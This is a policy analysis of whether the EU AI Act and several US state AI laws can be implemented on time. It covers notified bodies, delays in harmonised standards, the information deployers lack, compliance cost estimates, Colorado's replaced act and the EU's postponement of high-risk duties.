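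Unlike biometric systems, products can avoid the wait for a new designation. Under the amended Article 43, bodies already designated under product law may assess the AI inside those products, provided that officials checked certain points when they granted the designation. These include the body's independence and whether it has enough competent staff. If this works for the 51 medical bodies, they can start assessments without waiting for late member states to designate them under the AI Act. However, a medical designation may not show that a body understands AI, and someone will have to decide whether experience with ordinary medical software is enough.

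The text is also unclear about how long this arrangement lasts. The article requires such bodies to apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028 but sets no end date for their temporary power. Recital 18, however, gives them the power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire in late January 2028, six months before the product duties begin. A body that needs nine months to get its designation would have to apply by late April 2027 to avoid a gap in its authority. If it waited until the last day the article allows, it would get its designation in late October 2028, almost three months after manufacturers need their certificates. The article should prevail over the recital, but a body planning its hiring would want the Commission to confirm this.

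The amending law also lets some bodies submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. The product law's notifying authority handles the application unless the state names another. BSI (2026) thinks this could shorten designation and help bodies build capacity sooner. It would also help in states that have not yet named an AI authority. But a single application is possible only where the product law provides for it, so a legislator would have to check each product law.

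Even if every notified body is ready on time, there may be too few to meet demand. Suppose ten bodies start taking clients on 2 November 2027, each can handle ten assessments at once, and each assessment takes nine months. They will finish 100 by 2 August 2028. If 300 products need certificates, 200 will still lack them when the duty begins. Meeting the deadline would take 30 such bodies. The table therefore gives the latest dates for the last notified body a country needs, not the first.

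The same calculation applies to American bills that rely on approved verifiers. If California publishes its criteria for independent verification organizations on 1 May 2027 and then takes nine months to examine the first applicant, it will approve that applicant in February 2028, a month too late for developers who need an auditor when the Illinois duty begins.

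## Whether technical standards will be ready

Auditors and notified bodies work faster when there is already agreement on what they should check, which technical standards provide in product law. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and its provider to run a "risk management system", but it does not specify how to measure accuracy or document risk management.

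Suppose a provider sells software that sorts job applications into qualified and unqualified, and reports an error rate of 5%. If the test found five errors in 100 applications, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If it found 50 errors in 1,000, the range would be about 4% to 6.5%. A standard can specify the size of the test, how to choose the applications, who decides the right answer and what to record, so that an auditor can repeat the test. A risk management standard lists steps in order, and each step produces a document that the auditor can ask for.

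A standard is less suited to setting the pass mark, because whether 5% is "appropriate" depends on how much harm rejecting a qualified person does, and engineers have no special authority on that.

According to the European Commission's 2025 request for AI standards, systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, as far as the standards cover those articles. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

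### From the request to the Official Journal

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards. Experts nominated by the national bodies produce a draft. In the public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), any interested party in a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body. The experts then deal with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.

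Publication does not give the standard its legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the published text accurately reflects the law before submitting it for citation in the Official Journal.

As a rule of thumb, a new European standard takes about three years to reach publication. The table compares rough durations with the dates of EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to control its development work.

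| Stage | Usual time | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request and drafting | 18 to 24 months | May 2023 to October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Comments and formal approval | Several months, including 8 weeks for a vote | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | Weeks | July 2026 |
| Commission's review and citation | No fixed limit | 14 October 2026 |

The enquiry and approval dates come from two CEN-CENELEC catalogue entries, *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation to 14 October. The process took 41 months, and the public first saw a draft after 29 months.

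### Joint Technical Committee 21

CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is responsible for the work. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. That month, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) predicted delays and said drafts would go to public consultation over the summer.

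The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August. Meeting that deadline under the normal procedure was impossible because an enquiry and a formal vote together take about 20 weeks, and the first draft was still four months away from its enquiry.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that on 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed new AI projects unconnected with the Act. Two weeks later, they allowed a draft to be published directly after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote, and asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups from experts who were already active. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the step exceptional and temporary. If a draft skips the vote, comments from its enquiry are held over to the next version.

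JTC 21 also adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, which was probably more useful than dropping the eight-week vote. If the enquiry on EN 18286 lasted the usual 12 weeks, it ended in January 2026, and approval took almost five more months. Dropping the vote saves only part of that time, and none of the two and a half years before the enquiry.

By late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of these standards that the Commission had cited.

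| Subject | Document | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development |
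| Datasets and bias | prEN 18284 and 18283 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The risk management date comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The dates in the next two rows come from CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. Those in the last three rows come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Listed publication dates are only plans. The catalogue once gave 31 January 2027 for EN 18286, which came out six months before that date.

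CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The standard does help providers meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. But the requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and the standards devoted to them are still drafts. A maker of hiring software, for example, can now show that it has an orderly procedure for testing accuracy but still has no harmonised method for the test.

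### Four reasons for the delay

Work on the standards started late, and for at least the first year experts were writing methods for requirements that negotiators might still change. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 but did not request the standards until two years later. Legislators finished the text in 2024, and the Commission did not update its request to match until June 2025.

The experts also disagreed about the content. In June 2025, the working group responsible for quality management put two drafts to an internal ballot, and both drew "a substantial number of comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that JTC 21 had earlier decided not to develop two key standards jointly with the international standards bodies. This gave JTC 21 more control over the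 text, but it could no longer share the work with those bodies.

A shortage of experts is harder to prove because nobody has published how many hours they contributed, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. The boards would have had little reason to stop other projects if there had been enough people for everything. In a 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, JTC 21 asked national bodies to support newly appointed experts and submit high-quality comments. In July 2026, the committee still had 35 standards and other documents under development.

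The fourth cause is the kind of law involved. Standards bodies have long experience of electrical safety and machine guards, but the AI Act also asks providers to protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, Tartaro's 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Sassari, finds the Act's essential requirements vague and contestable, and argues that technical standards cannot provide the technical means to implement such requirements. In the hiring example, a standard can specify how to compare error rates for men and women, but experts could argue for years over how large a difference is acceptable, and more laboratory work would not settle the question.

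The order in which the drafts advanced gives this explanation some support. The draft on quality management, which is mostly about procedures and closest to what standards bodies already do, finished first. The drafts on bias and human oversight were still behind in July. Logging seems to be a counterexample, because recording what a system did is largely a technical matter, but its draft reached enquiry more than 15 months after the catalogue's target date. The harder subjects may have delayed it, since an older data sheet from Portail Qualité shows that logging once shared a single document with transparency and human oversight, before JTC 21 split the document into three.

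The causes need different remedies. The Commission could have asked earlier, and it could pay experts for their time. The fourth problem requires someone with a mandate to make the choice that the experts cannot.

### What a forecast in 2024 would have shown

When legislators adopted the Act in spring 2024, the request was about a year old, no draft standard was close to an enquiry, and most high-risk duties were due in August 2026. To check whether standards could be ready by then, an analyst needed to know only how long standards usually take. The table starts from May 2023 and allows three months for the Commission's review and citation. EN 18286 later took that long, but in 2024 an analyst would have had to guess the figure.

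| Time from request to publication | Published | Cited | Time left before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 months, the Commission's deadline | April 2025 | July 2025 | 13 months |
| 36 months, the usual time | May 2026 | August 2026 | None |
| 48 months, a year longer than usual | May 2027 | August 2027 | 12 months late |

The plan therefore worked only if JTC 21 finished in less than two-thirds of the usual time, on a new subject and while the law was still unfinished. If it had worked at average speed, providers would have received the standards in the month they had to comply. The rule of thumb would have been off by only two months for EN 18286, the quickest standard of the set. If the catalogue dates hold, the cybersecurity standard will take about 44 months and the logging standard about 48.

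Standards for the medical device regulation were also late. The Commission cited the first harmonised standards under it in July 2021, four years after the regulation was adopted and two months after it began to apply, even though drafters had decades of earlier medical device standards to build on.

The Commission could have kept an ambitious target for the committee while legislators set a later date for companies. The tight deadline had some justification for the committee, since committees tend to use all the time they get and the emergency measures of autumn 2025 suggest that pressure can speed them up. But the Commission and legislators used one optimistic schedule for both, so providers had to prepare for a duty without the method for performing it. The European Parliament and Council later blamed late standards and late authorities for the extra burden on companies.

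The same calculation applies to 2 December 2027, the new date for the listed high-risk uses. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard around 21 April 2027 and the logging standard around 12 May, leaving providers six or seven months to apply them. Any draft whose enquiry opens after 18 December 2026 would be cited too late, which would affect makers of biometric systems most.

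### Common specifications, ISO/IEC 42001 and codes of practice

Under Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications have the same legal effect as the standards.

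If the Commission wrote specifications itself, public officials would answer for the difficult choices, which is an advantage. This would not necessarily be quicker, because the Commission would need advice from many of the same experts who work in JTC 21, and taking them away from that work could delay the standards further. The Commission must also withdraw a specification once it cites a standard on the same subject, so a provider might have to rebuild its procedures twice in a few years.

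ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. A company can therefore already hire a certifier, and an American statute could already refer to the standard. But a certificate covers the organisation's management and does not establish that a particular hiring tool is accurate enough, or that a frontier developer's test of whether its model helps with biological weapons is adequate. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act's quality management duty.

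International work can be slow too. Adam Leon Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that when EN 18286 reached its enquiry in late 2025, it had overtaken an ISO/IEC draft on logging, which had reached consensus but was still weeks from its ballot. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed that draft as under development.

Frontier developers that follow harmonised standards would also gain a presumption of conformity for their general-purpose models, but European Parliament Research reports that the European Commission had not requested any such standards by October 2026. The Commission instead refers developers to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to harmonised standards. The code offers comparable practical guidance but gives no presumption of conformity. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed giving up its power to make such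 codes generally valid across the EU.

The code's main advantage is that it was written quickly. Independent experts started on it in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, in about a quarter of the time that EN 18286 needed, partly because they left hard questions open. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sets its own acceptable levels of risk, much as it would in a framework under the Illinois law. An auditor can use the code to see which topics a company has to cover, but not to judge whether the company's risk threshold is too high.

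If the Commission requested standards for these models in January 2027, the usual schedule would produce them in January 2030, and the Commission might cite them that April. By then, the tests they prescribe could be useless, since METR's tasks already worked badly on GPT-5.6 Sol. A frontier standard would do better to specify things that change slowly, such as how to report uncertainty or how to treat cheating, and put the tasks in an annex that can be updated within weeks.

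Illinois also depends on this work, because SB 315 refers to national and international standards but doesn't commission any. Until somebody writes standards for testing dangerous capabilities, a developer can comply by citing general management standards.

### Private committees and political choices

Critics object that this system lets private committees decide matters that belong to elected legislators. For example, a committee that sets how much worse a hiring tool may perform for one group than for another is deciding how much discrimination the law will tolerate. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, argues that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight. Standards can make this worse when the providers' employees help write them.

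The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up a complaint about how the Commission oversees the development of AI standards. The complainant had first questioned the Commission about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. In a later letter, the Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She was not fully satisfied, however, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

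Defenders can answer that a parliament cannot vote on sample sizes and that nobody has to use a standard. Outsiders have also had influence. Trade unions commented on the drafts, and the consumer organisation ANEC reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it took part in work on EN 18286 from the beginning. The public can object during the enquiry, and the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard.

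That answer is convincing for methods of measurement but less so for choices about rights. A small charity may be entitled to comment on a long technical draft but have nobody who can read it. The Commission reviews whether a standard fits the law, but many different standards would fit when the law only requires something "appropriate". The emergency procedure also weakens the safeguard the defenders rely on most, because if a draft skips the formal vote, an objection made during the enquiry cannot change the version that companies use first.

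The EESC, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, recommends in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* assessing standardisation requests before they are issued and keeping standards as technical tools. A legislative committee could similarly check each term that a bill leaves to a standard, asking whether two competent engineers with the same data could disagree about it only because they value different things. If so, the legislature should settle the point in the statute or name a public body to decide it. In the hiring example, the law would state the largest acceptable difference between groups, and the standard would explain how to measure it. The experts writing the standard would then have one less disagreement to resolve before the application date.

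## What deploying firms can do with the information they have

A standard for testing hiring software mostly helps the company that builds the software. The employer that buys it did not run the tests and may not know which model it uses, yet the AI Act gives the employer, as a deployer, its own duties.

It is harder to find out whether deployers can carry out a law than whether auditors can. A committee could hear from every frontier developer, but deployers include hospitals, banks, schools, recruitment agencies and town councils. A large bank may have staff who test its models, while a dental practice may rely on whoever set up its booking software, so a witness from one cannot speak for the other. Many deployers also know only what the seller tells them. Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, cite a 2020 survey in which 60% of organisations said they bought AI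 systems ready for use.

### What the AI Act asks of deployers

Most of the duties are in Article 26 of the Act and apply only to high-risk systems. Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment. As adopted in 2024, it applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

| Duty | Information needed | Who holds it |
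|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Intended purpose, accuracy, known limits, suitable input data | Provider |
| Assign human oversight | Typical errors; which staff have the time and authority to overrule the system | Provider for the errors, deployer for the staff |
| Keep logs for at least six months | A record of each use | Whoever runs the servers |
| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary | Normal performance; what happened after each decision | Provider for the first; deployer for the second, if anyone |
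| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Who is affected and how often; likely harms; how people can complain | Deployer, except for much of what it needs to know about harms |

A deployer can follow an instruction only if it can tell when the instruction applies. "Do not use on patients under 18" is easy to follow, but "Do not use on patients who differ from the test population" requires a description of that population. The draft Act required providers to specify suitable input data only "when appropriate", and Haataja and Bryson advised deleting those words. The final Act kept them, so a hospital may have to ask whether the provider ever tested the system on images from its type of scanner.

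Some of the information a deployer needs for human oversight may not exist. With a system that helps radiologists read scans, the provider knows how often it made mistakes in tests, and the hospital knows how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. Neither knows how often a tired radiologist will notice a mistake after the system has been right 200 times in a row. The hospital would have to run its own trial to find out.

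According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the deployer may hold no logs and still comply. A rejected job applicant who complains could then depend on the vendor for the logs, even though she has no contract with it.

Monitoring requires knowing how decisions turned out. A bank learns when a borrower defaults but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it sees only one kind of error. Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer must also suspend the system if its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients can suspend it safely only if staff can still sort patients themselves.

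In the rights assessment, the deployer mostly records things it already knows, such as how it will use the system and whom this will affect. Only in the section on specific harms must it take account of information from the provider. A deployer that received only a brochure could complete every section without learning anything.

### Whether firms can tell that the rules apply

All these duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft Act. The systems came from public sources and covered ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. For each one, appliedAI asked whether it met the Act's definition of an AI system, whether it fell within the Act's scope, whether it was prohibited, and whether it was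 high-risk.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The true share of high-risk systems in this sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

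Many of the difficult cases arose because the draft left a few words undefined. It covered software that allocates "tasks" to workers but did not explain how allocating a task differs from recommending one. It also covered "safety components", but a system that predicts when a lift needs repair is often not part of the lift. A bank that searches for money laundering because the law requires it might or might not be acting on behalf of the police.

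These results probably overstate the legal uncertainty. Some descriptions were too short to classify, and officials told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. The initiative also works with companies that would have to comply. But specialists did the classifying, using a method they developed with partner companies, and an ordinary deployer reading the Act alone would probably do worse.

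The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* points out that the 2023 exercise could not take into account the final Act's exemption for some listed systems that pose no significant risk. In a later study of 628 start-ups, the institute could not classify 69, or 11%. Of the rest, 25.4% were high-risk. The lower share of unclear cases is encouraging, but a start-up that sells one product is easier to classify than the many uses of AI inside a large company.

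The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, with a consultation open until 23 July. Under the original timetable, the duties for the listed uses would have started ten days later.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification on the purpose that the provider specifies, so even clear guidelines leave the deployer dependent on the provider. A firm can also accidentally take on a provider's much heavier duties under Article 25. If a manager uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the firm may have given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Its duties would then include a conformity assessment of a system it cannot inspect.

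Some firms have trouble even listing their AI systems. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes asking rooms of people to name every AI system they use. They name three or four, then someone in human resources mentions a screening tool on trial and someone in the legal team mentions software that sorts contracts. Few teams have a written decision on whether each system is high-risk. This is one adviser's experience, and firms that seek advice may be better or worse prepared than others. A legislature could measure readiness more reliably by asking a random sample of firms to produce their lists than by asking whether they feel ready.

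### What the early cost estimates counted

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the costs of the AI Act in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the Commission. They assumed a typical AI system worth €170,000 and put the cost of meeting the requirements at €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the system's value. They then assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and deducted the cost of work that companies already did. That left a cost to the EU economy of €347 million to €726 million in 2025, excluding conformity assessments.

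The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same study to estimate costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS, which worked on the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since the study's higher forecast of EU investment for 2021 to 2025 adds up to about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

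The share of high-risk systems therefore matters far more than the cost of any one task. The table applies different shares to the study's higher forecast for 2025.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Basis | Yearly cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low end of the Commission's range | €0.36 billion |
| 10% | Assumption in the CEPS-led study | €0.73 billion |
| 18% | Clear cases in the 106-system sample | €1.3 billion |
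| 58% | Clear and unclear cases | €4.2 billion |
| 100% | All AI | €7.3 billion |
| 100%, with no deduction for existing practice | All AI | €11.4 billion |

The two middle rows are only illustrations, because the sample counts systems while the study measures investment. Still, uncertainty about classification alone changes the cost estimate by a factor of more than three.

The other dispute was about existing practice. The Commission argued that companies already make their systems accurate and robust in order to sell them. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, told Tech Monitor that this, if true, "undermines the need for the law". The Commission answered that it could not leave fundamental rights to companies' good will. Both the cost and the benefit of a requirement come mainly from firms that do not already meet it, so a legislature that deducts a large part of the cost for existing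 practice should also expect less benefit.

Mueller also counted the cost of a quality management system, which the CEPS-led study had put at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called including that cost misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. Haataja and Bryson warn in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021) against treating the study and the Commission's own impact assessment as one source, since the Commission left out some costs that the study had included.

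Haataja and Bryson looked at costs for deployers as well as providers. The CEPS-led model has no separate figure for deployers and assumes that providers pass on their costs and that everyone in the chain shares them equally. It also leaves out legal advice, which costs €250 to €1,600 an hour, although companies told the researchers they would need it for every requirement.

In Renda and colleagues' cost estimate, the item closest to a deployer's work is human oversight, at €7,764 a year for each system. Most of this pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time, perhaps 170 hours. If a hospital's system reads 100 scans a day and a doctor spends two minutes checking each result, that takes more than 1,200 hours a year. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the cost would vary greatly with the type of oversight. A committee could get a better estimate by asking a few deployers how many decisions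 their systems make and how long a proper check takes.

### Colorado's Act that never took effect

Colorado adopted a broad law on deployers, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and run a risk management programme. They also had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

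When a system contributed to a decision, the deployer had to tell the person affected. If the decision went against that person, the deployer had to give reasons and offer a chance to correct the data and to appeal. The deployer also had to report any discrimination it discovered to the Attorney General. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from part of these duties. The drafters had noticed that deployers lacked information, so they required developers to supply what an impact assessment needed, but only "to the extent feasible".

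Critics immediately objected to the Act's broad scope, the burden on businesses adopting AI and uncertainty about how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In his signing statement, he noted that discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. He asked legislators to reconsider this before the Act took effect.

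An employer can tell its staff not to discriminate, but it has to compare results across groups to know whether its software discriminates. Many employers don't record every applicant's race or disability.

The Act was due to apply from February 2026. EPIC reports that attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session. In a special session that August, legislators delayed the date to 30 June 2026 but left the duties unchanged, which gave deployers five more months without giving them any more information. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court. Enterprise DNA, a commercial vendor, reports that a magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the US Justice Department later joined the suit.

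On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, in what Morrison Foerster (2026) calls a "last-minute overhaul", so the 2024 Act will never take effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. At the end of 2026, the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that xAI's suit could still delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

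The legislature largely removed the duties that required deployers to understand how a system behaves, and kept those they can perform with their own records. These cuts fit the view that the original Act asked for information deployers didn't have, but a legislature trying only to please industry might have made them too. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that firms would avoid the state. No deployer ever had to comply, so nobody knows how many could have, and a trial with 20 employers in 2024 would have produced better evidence on that question than two years of argument did.

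### How rules for frontier developers reach deployers

The Californian, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models place no duties on ordinary deployers, but will still affect them through their contracts with developers. A developer that promises in its safety framework to prevent dangerous uses will write restrictions into those contracts. If a contract forbids customers to let an agent act without supervision, a hospital may have to redesign its work. A small clinic, unlike a large bank, can't negotiate such terms, so it has to accept them or find another supplier.

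Developers also have to publish more documentation, but much of it doesn't cover what deployers need to know. A bank can't use a report on whether a model could help build a weapon to find out how often the model misreads payslips. The AI Act requires developers to pass information to the companies that build on their models, so the bank gets only what those companies put in their own instructions.

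Safety measures can also change or remove the model itself. If a developer adds a filter that blocks questions about toxic chemicals, a hospital's poisons unit could suddenly find that its assistant refuses questions it used to answer. An emergency shutdown order, of the kind California's Government Operations Agency has proposed, would remove the assistant altogether. A legislature considering such a power should ask hospitals and utilities what they would do in the first hour without the model.

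### A bank whose model changes after its assessment

In this hypothetical case, a bank buys software that reads loan applications and recommends whether to lend. A software firm built it on a frontier developer's model, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the bank is its deployer. The bank completes its rights assessment in January 2028. The firm's tests show that the software wrongly recommends refusing 5% of applicants who would repay, and that the rate is the same for people who write in their second language.

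Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply to the bank each year. In March, the developer updates the model. The software firm repeats its test of overall accuracy, gets a better result and tells the bank that performance has improved.

| | Applicants who would repay | Wrongly refused before | Wrongly refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 360 (4%) |
| Second-language writers | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 90 (9%) |
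| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 450 (4.5%) |

The firm's message is accurate, but the bank's assessment is now wrong about the group most likely to need its protection. The bank should update the assessment if the facts in it have changed, but it has no reason to think they have. It can't find the problem in its own records either, because it never learns that the people it refused would have repaid.

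The software firm has to decide whether the update is a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment. It would not be one if the firm had foreseen the change and covered it in the original assessment. The Act requires the instructions to describe such planned changes, but a firm can hardly describe what another company will do to its own model two months later. If the developer replaces the model under the same name, the firm may not notice.

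The bank could catch the problem with old files. Its staff decided on loans before it bought the software, and it knows which of those borrowers repaid. It could run 700 second-language applications from borrowers who repaid through both versions of the software. The old version would reject about 35 and the new one about 63, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The test misses people whom the staff wrongly refused, but it needs no access to the model's internals.

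To run the test, the bank needs notice of the update, access to both versions at once, and a lawful way to keep and use the old files. It also needs to know which applicants wrote in a second language. The first two depend on the software firm, which depends on the developer. A contract could require 60 days' notice and the right to stay on the old version during that time. A statute could make those terms compulsory for high-risk uses, so that small deployers, as well as large banks, would get them.

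Such a rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, since no developer should have to keep a model running for 60 days after discovering that attackers can control it. In those cases, the developer could notify customers immediately and explain what it changed. The bank would then have to either trust the new version or return to manual decisions until it finished its test.

A committee can check how close deployers are to being able to do this. It could ask 20 of them, chosen at random from different industries, to find out which model version one of their systems uses, when it last changed and what error rate the supplier measured afterwards. Two weeks should be enough. If most cannot answer, the bill needs to require suppliers to provide this information before it can sensibly place a duty on deployers.

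## How missing auditors and standards lead to postponement

Colorado and the EU both postponed their start dates before anyone had to comply. A legislature that imposes a duty without checking whether people can perform it may discover that they can't only as the start date approaches, when the quickest remedy is to delay it.

### From a missing input to a late amendment

The delay develops in five steps:

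1. The statute fixes a date for the duty, and other bodies have to finish their work before then.
2. One of them is late. The AI Act's date for companies did not depend on whether standards committees and national governments met their own deadlines, so the companies simply had less time.
3. Firms cannot show that they comply, because the standard, certifier or auditor they need does not exist.
4. Firms ask the legislature for relief, and officials who would have to enforce the duty may join them.
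5. The legislature amends the law shortly before the date, when it has little time to do anything except move it.

The third step covers two different problems, although firms with either one will tell legislators that they cannot comply. If a maker of face recognition software needs a certificate and cannot find a notified body, it has to stay off the market. A maker of hiring software can check its own system without a standard, but it can't be sure that the authorities will accept its method. The first firm needs more time or a different procedure, while guidance or a lenient first year might be enough for the second.

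Firms that expect a delay also have a reason to stop preparing. Suppose a firm that waits will pay an extra €100,000 for rushed work if the date holds, but will save €50,000 if the date moves. If p is the chance of a delay, waiting saves money on average when p × 50,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 100,000, or when p is above two-thirds. As more firms conclude that a delay is this likely, more of them will be unprepared, and their case for moving the date gets stronger. One postponement probably also raises every firm's estimate of p for the next deadline.

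Illinois could also postpone its audit requirement. A large frontier developer that could not find a competent auditor in 2028 would have a good argument for delay, even if it had not searched very hard.

### The EU's postponement

By autumn 2025, the EU's standards committee had missed two deadlines and many member states had no authorities in place, even though most high-risk duties under the AI Act were due on 2 August 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*, the Commission had been "publicly firm" that it would not delay the Act, but it proposed a delay on 19 November.

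The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives reasons for postponement in a memorandum and in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law. Consultations had revealed "implementation challenges that could jeopardise the effective entry into application of key provisions". According to Recital 22, the "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" were late, as were the "national competent authorities". These delays could raise costs "in a way that does not justify maintaining their initial date of application".

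The Commission itself was responsible for some of the missing guidance. Its memorandum lists a dozen sets of guidelines still in preparation, including one on how to designate the bodies that certify AI systems.

The Commission proposed to tie the start date to readiness. The duties would begin after "a decision of the Commission confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Providers of the listed high-risk uses would then have six months to comply, and makers of regulated products would have twelve. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would still start on fixed long-stop dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

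The draft did not define "adequate". Under Recital 22, the measures "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines", so the Commission could have declared the system ready based on its own guidelines. The recital's examples do not include notified bodies or national authorities, although it lists late authorities as a reason for the delay. The duties for a medical device could therefore have started once every standard existed, even if nobody could certify the device.

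CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would have no firm date and that the Commission could move the deadlines again. The first objection was fair, but the second was overstated, because the Commission could only have chosen a date up to the long-stop date. Any later date would have needed another law.

The trigger would probably have made little difference. If the logging standard moves as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around 12 May 2027. A decision that day would have started the duties for listed uses on 12 November, 20 days before the long-stop date. Several other standards are further behind.

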